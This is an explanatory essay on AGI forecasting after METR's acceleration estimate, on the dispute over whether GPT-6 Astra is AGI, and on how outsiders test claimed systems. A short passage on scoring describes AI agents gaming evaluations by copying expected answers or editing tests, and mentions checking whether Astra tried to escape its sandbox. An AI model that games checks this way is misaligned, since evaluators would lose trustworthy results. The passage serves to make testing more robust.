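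The revenue method starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The method extends that relationship to the revenue expected of a company that had just built an AC, and that revenue figure is again a guess.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The methods are less independent than they look, because one person with one general view of AI progress chose the inputs to all of them. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland, however, had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift inputs.

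After their own adjustments, the three authors gave these dates for an AC:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters shared a model and the same evidence, yet their medians differ by more than two years and their 90% dates by 40 years. In August they also clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had been vague about this before, so a small part of any change since April could come from answering a slightly different question.

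### Filtering the model in November

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to three times as fast plausible. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

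Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given a less than 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November.

Accelerating AI progress by a factor of 1.7 requires making researchers much more than 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the case of a doubling. AI models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If each normally accounts for half of progress and computing power keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Software progress depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress with the same computing power for experiments takes nine times the labor.

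Cotra adds that faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about ten times the labor. Without that adjustment, the same steps turn a 1.7-fold acceleration into nearly six times the labor.

The update kept the model's equations and input ranges but discarded every simulated run that did not match the 1.7. Each run is a complete history that includes a pace of progress for November 2026 and a date for SAR, so this is ordinary conditioning applied to histories instead of dates. The SAR dates in the remaining runs form the new arrival distribution.

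The median date for SAR among the surviving runs was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, because most runs that passed through 1.7 in November had been speeding up more steeply than a rise from 1.2 would suggest.

They compared the filtered model with simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
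| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI automates its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson also gave a date in 2027, assuming software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. Most of the extrapolations leave out the speedup from further automation, so the authors had reason to think their dates were too late. But staff may exaggerate how much AI speeds up their work.

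Influenced mainly by METR's report, all the authors settled on 2027 as the likely year for SAR, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### How much the filter can bear

The surviving runs use combinations of inputs that the model's authors had thought very unlikely. The authors set the input ranges to what they considered plausible, and had little reason to examine combinations that appeared in fewer than one run in 25. The February date depends on those combinations. The authors looked into why the model had failed to predict the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusions.

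In the median case among the surviving runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which can be checked against test results. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cited in August, put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research-taste tasks that have verifiable answers. METR's November tests suggest otherwise. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Anthropic's internal models may be better than those METR tested, but choosing what to measure is close to the forecasting model's definition of research taste.

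The filter also treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. A more cautious method would keep all the runs and weight each one by how probable METR's finding would be if that run were true. Suppose 80% of the runs have an acceleration below 1.3 in November, 16% are between 1.3 and 1.7, and 4% are above 1.7. If the probability of METR's finding is 5%, 40% and 80% in these three cases, weighting raises the share of the fastest runs from 4% to 24%, while the strict filter raises it to 100%. These three probabilities are invented, but applying the strict filter amounts to setting the first two to zero.

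Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic had done so. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. This would do little to lower METR's estimate of AI's contribution. METR estimates that the pace of progress doubled and that AI contributed a factor of 1.7, which already leaves a factor of about 1.2 for other causes. Experimental computing power would have to have much more than doubled to account for half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli expects it does.

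His argument about labor is stronger. He calculates that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, and he doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%.

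GPT-5.2 dates from the end of METR's comparison period or soon after, so the question covers roughly the right span of time. But it concerns another company, and Anthropic could be further ahead. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is slightly higher than the survey implies.

The simpler extrapolations give the November forecast less independent support than their number suggests. The research-taste method takes its recent pace from the same acceleration, and others use what Anthropic or its staff report about their own work. The forecasters also made these extrapolations after reading METR's report, when they already knew that their old dates looked too late. The uplift-per-ECI method gives July 2027 if they assume there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, and December if they trust the staff's reports.

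The result is easy to test. The filtered model gives an even chance that SAR will exist by the end of February 2027. If spring 2027 passes without SAR, that would count heavily against the filter, but much less against the authors' broader forecast for the whole year.

### Does the trend keep steepening?

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) provides a separate check that doesn't use Anthropic's internal data. Epoch AI took four measures of AI ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. It compared the curves by fitting each to the earlier results and measuring how well it predicted the next six months, then adding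 another result and repeating the test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it might miss a change of pace.

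The study supports the shorter doubling times that the AI Futures Project adopted in April, but it gives much weaker support for a trend that keeps steepening. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time, and the line for reasoning models is steeper but still straight. Several curves that keep bending upward also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. Two forecasters who agree on every past result can get very different dates for an AC if one extends the straight line and the other extends one of the curves.

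The cause of the acceleration also matters. Epoch AI links it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which may be unrelated to AI doing research. A single improvement in training can raise the pace once without causing further increases. If AI's contribution to research is raising the pace, each gain should help produce the next, which is the mechanism behind the forecasting model's early dates. METR's evidence for such a contribution concerns the year after October 2025, most of which Epoch AI's April study could not cover.

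The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train AI on them automatically. Progress in these fields is directly relevant to an AC but less relevant to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the group's milestone for AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli points out that METR's report doesn't cover the step from SAR to that milestone. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think AI will lack data from fields outside AI research.

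Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, real work would lag the trend by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than four months, and the delay could be much greater than 20 months.

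This is a serious problem for forecasts based only on time horizons. It affects the uplift method less, because uplift is supposed to describe real work, but the uplift figures come largely from people's impressions of their own speed.

### Forecasters who were not surprised

Some observers had expected roughly what METR found. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor changes to his forecast. The companies had been saying for some time that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many of the November revisions looked like people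 making up for earlier failures to update.

Forecasters who thought an acceleration of 1.7 fairly likely should revise less than those who gave it a 4% chance. But if both groups agree about what it implies, they should hold similar views after seeing it. Here the surprised forecasters ended up with an earlier date than Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

They still disagree about how likely a company is to go from an acceleration of 1.7 to SAR in little more than a year. No company has done this yet, so neither side can base its estimate on past cases.

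## What a claim that AGI exists must state, and who decides

The AI Futures Project defined the milestone it expects in 2027, so people will be able to check whether a company has reached it. A claim that AGI already exists has to be equally specific for anyone to check it. The strongest recent claim, about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was much vaguer.

### The Astra declaration

Greg Brockman hedged at the launch briefing on September 3, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Information Age reports. He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He also said "I think we're there," according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026),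 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this answer as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the launch, Brockman thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", but he wasn't sure which.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* dates to September 1. He also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring its arrival would not matter.

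The body of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't mention AGI except in the names of tests. It compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model and with competitors, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out the same week. Some of the results were:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 7.8% | 99.9% | not given |
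| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 78.5% | 100% | not given |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions, with tools) | not given | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many tests combined) | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

Astra looks like a different kind of system from its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, but on the combined index it gained 0.3 points and trailed Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall ability should probably have said the same of Claude Fable 5.1. The table also has no human scores, so Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench doesn't show whether it does that work better or worse than a person.

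ARC-AGI-3 does have a human comparison. Its games have no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play them. The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

Brockman cited the result, but the foundation wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it released the test, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much more open-ended. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

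Astra also soon stopped standing out on the test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% earlier in 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%, so if that score is enough for AGI, all three companies have built it.

### The dispute over the label

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". That standard is very strict, because failing one such task would disqualify a system that could do most adults' jobs. Walsh and Brockman could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI, because their standards differ.

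Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions. What counts as "economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's charter, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and it leaves out things such as care and ethical judgment. OpenAI has also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked which humans this meant, what the systems had to be smarter at, and what tools they could use. She did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to support that judgment. But without a stable definition, nobody can establish that Astra falls short of AGI either, so her argument shows that Brockman's claim is untestable rather than false.

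By 2024 some prominent computer scientists had argued that language models were already AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A month before the Astra launch, OpenAI's chief futurist Joshua Achiam made a similar case in a podcast (Achiam and Jaffee 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). He believed society might have crossed the threshold without noticing, because people quickly get used to abilities that would have amazed them a few years earlier.

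Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives the best version of the argument without endorsing it. The argument is that a system has the ability people wanted from AGI if it produces expert-level work across a wide range of paid mental tasks. On this view, critics who also require it to solve contrived puzzles, or to have a memory like an educated adult's, are changing the standard to one that no system could meet soon, however useful it was.

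This argument grew stronger in 2026. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, so critics can no longer reply that AI does well only on tasks resembling its training data. The argument's weak point is the "wide range" of tasks, because the person making the claim usually chooses them. Scores are near 100% on mathematics and hacking but 41% on AutomationBench.

### What makes the claim testable

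A testable claim starts with a definition and a threshold. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a standard that is easy to apply. They listed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The AGI Society included their list in its comparison of Astra with proposed tests. People who object to the tasks or the threshold can still agree on whether a system has passed.

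The range of tasks has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how that range has shrunk over the decades. AGI originally meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most researchers limited it to work at a computer, and more recently some limited it further to most of the economically valuable part of that work. A system could meet the definition partly because the tasks had become easier.

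The comparison group matters just as much, because a typical adult, a well-educated adult and a specialist set very different standards. Even the ARC-AGI-3 baseline involves a choice, since it covers only the people who completed each level. Including those who gave up would have made the baseline easier to beat.

Without a cost limit, a system might qualify as AGI by spending thousands of dollars on a task a person does for a few dollars. According to Science News, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per puzzle on the original ARC-AGI test in an efficient setting and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. A limit based on human cost must also state how that cost is measured. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, but calculates that the electricity to run their brains would have cost 0.067 cents. A limit based on electricity would be about 19,000 times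 stricter than one based on pay.

A claim must also say which system it is about and what setup is allowed. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. Its best score was 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra did not do.

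Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalize and check it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several AI systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them.

Finally, someone must judge whether the claim is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does this by vote, while Brockman left it to each reader. These are the choices made in three prominent definitions: OpenAI's charter, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, and a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors.

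| | OpenAI's charter | DeepMind's levels of AGI | Hendrycks and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Economically valuable work | Quality of performance and breadth, rated separately | Ten cognitive abilities |
| Threshold | Better than humans at "most" of it | A ladder from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" | Parity on the whole set |
| Comparison group | Humans, not specified further | Unskilled people at the lowest AGI level, human percentiles above it | A well-educated adult |
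| Range of tasks | Not listed | A wide range of non-physical tasks, not listed | Tests adapted from human psychology |
| Cost limit | None | None | None |
| Judge | None | None beyond the researchers' own ratings | The researchers, using their own tests |

DeepMind's framework is less precise than it looks. Its lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, called it "very practical", but Scientific American notes that it doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure the human standard. The researchers rated ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI", one level below "Competent", which is the closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

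### One system, several verdicts

Imagine a system that outperforms professionals at all office work but can't do anything physical, and that remembers earlier projects only by reading notes it wrote at the time. Suppose office work accounts for 60% of all wages but only 45% of working hours.

This system is AGI under the charter's definition if "most economically valuable work" means most wages, but not if it means most hours. DeepMind's levels cover only non-physical tasks, so the system would probably rank high on them, although its exact level would depend on which tasks the examiners chose. It would not meet the AI Impacts survey's definition of HLMI because it can't wire a house.

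Under the definition by Hendrycks and co-authors, whether the imaginary system counts as AGI depends on whether examiners accept written notes as memory. If they do, the system could match an educated adult on all ten abilities, but it fails if it must remember without notes. When Hendrycks and co-authors tested the systems of 2025, they found strong knowledge but critical weaknesses in storing long-term memories.

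People already disagree about this. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores its memories in the model itself or on a "scratchpad", as long as it learns and adapts. OpenAI has since given Astra a way to keep notes during long programming projects and search its earlier work. The ARC-AGI-3 setups raise much the same question, since they differ in what the model may carry from one move to the next, and Astra's score changes by 37 points depending on the setup.

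### A method for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones, a researcher in Mexico, published a procedure in June 2026 for assessing definitions of AGI. It groups them into five types according to what they count as an achievement, and rates one example of each type as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- Can competent people agree on the outcome of a test?
- Does the definition require ability across different fields?
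- Is it clear whether the system must act autonomously?
- Is the standard of comparison exact?
- Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

Aguilera Briones then applied each type to the common argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025.

| Type (example) | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Are current systems AGI? |
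|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (common usage) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, with suitable tasks |
| Economic replacement (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels of capability (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "Emerging" |
| Human mental abilities (Hendrycks and co-authors) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
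| Efficient learning (the ARC-AGI tests) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The only definition that clearly allows a "yes" has the lowest ratings. According to Aguilera Briones, the argument is appealing because it takes the phrase "well-educated adult" from a demanding standard, under which a system must match such a person on every ability, but requires only that the system do better on tasks the advocate selects.

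The ratings measure how well a definition would settle a public dispute, so the stricter definitions' better ratings don't make them true. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a forecaster might prefer a definition tied to measurable trends, even if it made a poor public standard. One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring, and nobody has yet tested whether other people would give the same ratings.

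The "no" from the ARC-AGI tests is also out of date. It relied on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored about 94–96% on that version of the test. The foundation still doesn't call them AGI, because it defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and no set of puzzles covers every skill. Even a perfect score therefore cannot confirm a claim of AGI, though a low score can count against one. The "high" rating for an agreed test seems too generous for anyone who needs to know when AGI has arrived.

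### Who certifies arrival

Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition, who decides whether a system meets it, what they stand to gain, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not rate the answers, because a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it.

OpenAI wrote its charter's definition, can revise it internally, and has named no outside certifier. It can also gain from either verdict, since announcing AGI helps to raise money and denying that it has AGI may reduce regulation. DeepMind's researchers rated their own company's models along with others. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include people from AI laboratories and safety organizations, wrote their definition and ran the tests themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its rules and prizes but keeps control of the tasks.

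OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave the term "AGI" legal force. Under the terms that applied from 2019, OpenAI would reportedly make the initial decision that AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies announced that, until AGI arrived, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to offering its models through the Azure cloud service. Under these new terms, which lasted a few months, OpenAI would declare that AGI had arrived and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration.

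The panel addressed a conflict of interest. An early declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's exclusive rights, while a late one would have benefited Microsoft. But the arrangement was a private contract, and the public could not read all of it or appeal a decision.

In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft's license became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. According to Aguilera Briones, the companies did not publicly explain the change or say whether the panel still had a role. In September, Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. An executive could now say "I think we're there" without any contractual consequences. A year earlier, an official declaration of AGI would have ended valuable rights, and from October 2025 it would also have had to satisfy the panel.

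OpenAI still had commercial reasons to claim AGI. Information Age puts OpenAI's value at more than $852 billion and reports that the company was preparing to go public. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but thought OpenAI still needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

The problem affects governments as well as investors, because governments may write AGI into laws and strategies. Aguilera Briones argues that countries without leading laboratories should at least be able to challenge a definition written elsewhere, check locally whether a system meets it, and refuse later changes. This proposal is part of the author's wider research program, and the author acknowledges in the paper that they would benefit professionally if institutions adopted it.

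### If progress is continuous

Altman objects to declaring AGI because he thinks it has no single moment of arrival. In 2024 he no longer thought of it as "a moment in time", and in January 2025 he said that some people would call each of OpenAI's five levels of AI progress AGI, as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. By September 2026 he preferred to call it a "continuous ramp". Brockman said he had once expected a point that everyone would recognize, but that events had turned out differently. The computer scientist Ben Recht, who is more skeptical, told Science News that he didn't think it mattered whether AI models were generally intelligent. People can judge a tool by what it does and what it costs without settling that question.

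They are probably right that AGI will have no natural boundary. But a quantity can rise smoothly and still pass a chosen value on a particular date, as a child's height does. How much the choice of threshold matters depends on how fast progress is. Suppose one forecaster says AGI will arrive when METR's 80% time horizon reaches one month of work, and another says eight months. The second threshold is three doublings beyond the first. If the horizon doubles every four months, their dates are a year apart. If it doubles every two and a half years, close to what the LEAP experts' answers implied for the years after 2026, the dates are seven and a half years apart. The exact threshold may therefore seem unimportant to someone at a laboratory who sees very fast progress, but it matters a great deal to anyone who thinks progress could slow down.

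A forecaster who abandons the threshold altogether can't forecast when AGI will arrive, because she hasn't defined the event she is predicting. She can't remove past years from her distribution of arrival dates, because she can't tell whether AGI arrived in them. Nobody can score her prediction either. Someone who predicted AGI by 2026 could quote Brockman and claim success, while someone who predicted 2040 could quote Walsh and claim the prediction could still come true.

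She can accept that progress is continuous and use several thresholds, with a separate probability curve for each. One might cover most office work, measured by wages, another might cover every desk job, and a third might add physical work. The Astra launch would then have raised some of her probabilities much more than others.

When a decision depends on an ability that grows continuously, OpenAI itself uses a threshold. Fried explains that the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity applies to a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI formally designated Astra as its first model to reach that level and restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

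## How a claimed system is tested by outsiders

Even with an agreed definition of AGI, someone has to test the system. A skeptical tester starts with free or cheap checks, such as whether a download link works, because one run of a hidden benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Is there a system to use?

When Integral AI announced its "AGI-capable" model in December 2025, its press release mentioned an "interactive sandbox" but named no benchmark, paper or outside tester. A news summary on the community site Skool, *Tokyo Startup Claims It Built A Brain Inspired AGI That Teaches Itself*, found no independent verification either.

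The company's main criterion, that the system must teach itself new skills, would be easy to test. After the company had stopped changing the system, an outsider could choose a skill, put the robot in an unfamiliar room and see whether it learns the skill. Testing the energy criterion would require metering the computers and agreeing on how much energy a person uses to learn the same skill. Until someone runs these tests, the claim is neither confirmed nor refuted, and the company's announcement is the only evidence for it.

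Prothean Systems gave outsiders more to examine. It claimed to have solved 400 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which it described as novel puzzles with no training data. But according to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, the benchmark has only 360 evaluation tasks, including those in its two hidden sets.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, does list 400 public training tasks taken from the first ARC test. If Prothean meant those, its system solved practice puzzles whose answers anyone can download. Its reported time works out to about two milliseconds per task, enough to look up a stored answer.

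The code behind Prothean's online demonstration also did much less than the company described. aphyr found that what the company called a nine-stage compression system was a single call to a free library based on an algorithm from 1984. An "integrity firewall" that supposedly kept the AI aligned only searched for three text patterns, such as email addresses and card numbers. The white paper's formula for a data tree gave a tree with six nodes a height of eight, but a tree that tall needs at least nine nodes.

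Prothean could reply that the demonstration is separate from the real system, and outsiders can't rule that out by inspecting the demonstration in a browser. But the claim about 400 evaluation tasks is wrong whatever the company has in private. aphyr suspects that language models wrote much of the material, and warns that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot can convince even experts that they have made a breakthrough. The people behind a false claim may therefore believe it.

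If a system does work when outsiders try it, they know that something produces the output. They don't yet know what.

### Is it the system described?

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was supposedly a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with extra training in checking its own answers. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Reflection 70B scored no better than the older Llama 3 and well below Llama 3.1 on the knowledge test MMLU (VentureBeat, 2024).

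Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private API, a connection to a model running on someone else's computers. Artificial Analysis got impressive results through the API, though below the announced ones, and said it could not verify what it was testing. HyperWrite then uploaded new weights, which did significantly worse than the private API, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

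Users suspected the API was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It seemed to split text into different fragments than a Llama model would, and it sometimes left out the word "Claude", as if a filter were removing it. Sahil Chaudhary was running the API, and his company, Glaive AI, had supplied training data. He denied using another company's model or filtering any words.

A good score through a private API shows that some system can do the work, but not who built it or whether a person is answering the hard questions. Testers can rule out hidden human help by running the system on their own computers without an internet connection. If the developer won't allow that, the testers can send thousands of questions at once, more than any team of people could answer in time.

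An honest developer can also fail this check. In results reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 32 times on each of 11 hosting services, using questions from a 2025 mathematics competition. Eight services had a median score of 93.3%, but Amazon's was only 80%, and two of the eight had scored lower in an earlier version of the results. The weights were supposed to be identical, so the differences probably came from how each service ran them. Shumer's excuse was plausible at first, but it became much weaker when the replacement weights also fell short.

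### Does it pass questions it has not seen?

If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may include a public test's questions and answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new questions, but 30% of the test was in its training data and it has memorized all of those answers. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%.

Developers can search the training data for copies of test questions, as HyperWrite said it had done. But Nvidia researcher Jim Fan pointed out, in remarks reported by The Decoder, that a developer can train on reworded questions or generate new ones that closely resemble the test. Fan considered this easy to do, and he trusted only private tests and blind comparisons by human judges.

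Comparing a system's scores on public and hidden questions gives some idea of how much memorization raised its public score. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* made this comparison in 2024 for the first ARC test. A program that had won the 2020 competition fell from 39% on public questions to 17% on hidden ones. Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 also lost between a third and almost half of their scores. ARC Prize says the public questions were easier, so memorization doesn't explain the whole drop. A system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on public questions and 43% on hidden ones, which is good evidence that its method worked on new puzzles.

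Secret questions don't remove the problem if they are too similar to the public ones. When ARC Prize (2025) tested Gemini 3, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning included green and magenta, the correct colors for those numbers in ARC puzzles. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, but could not tell how much this helped or whether Google had intended it. Passing a test with secret questions therefore shows that a system can solve new problems of a familiar kind, but is weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar ones.

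### Is the marking right?

A month after the Reflection 70B launch, Chaudhary published a review that blamed part of the discrepancy on a bug in the evaluation code. The code had mishandled responses from an outside API, which inflated some of the scores. A second VentureBeat (2024) article gives both sets of results:

| Test | Announced | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |
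| GPQA (advanced science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |

Reflection 70B's reported score of 99.2% on GSM8K should have looked suspicious from the start. Some of the test's official answers are wrong, as DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source LLM or a scam?* notes, so a model that solved every problem correctly would lose points.

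Most of the revised scores are not much lower, but they come from Chaudhary, so they aren't outside confirmation. He released the weights, training data and code for others to check. Critics replied that a month was long enough to train a new model to fit the story. Shumer conceded that Reflection 70B had not achieved the benchmark scores originally reported.

Chaudhary described his bug as an accident, but an AI agent that can run programs may exploit weak scoring code without anyone telling it to. It can copy the expected answers if they are in a folder it can open, and it can make the tests pass if it can edit them. Testers can keep the answers on a separate machine and review what the agent did. ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in an extra experiment and reported no evidence that Astra had tried to break out of its sealed environment.

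### What did it cost, and how do people do?

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden questions from the first ARC test within a computing limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. François Chollet, who created the test, gave these figures in a statement that Willison (2024) quoted. The lower score is better evidence of a usable ability, because the higher one took far more spending.

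Low cost suggests that a system didn't succeed just by trying a huge number of possibilities. But testers usually report the price a customer pays, and a company can sell below its own costs to win customers. The price of a test run is also a poor guide to the cost of training.

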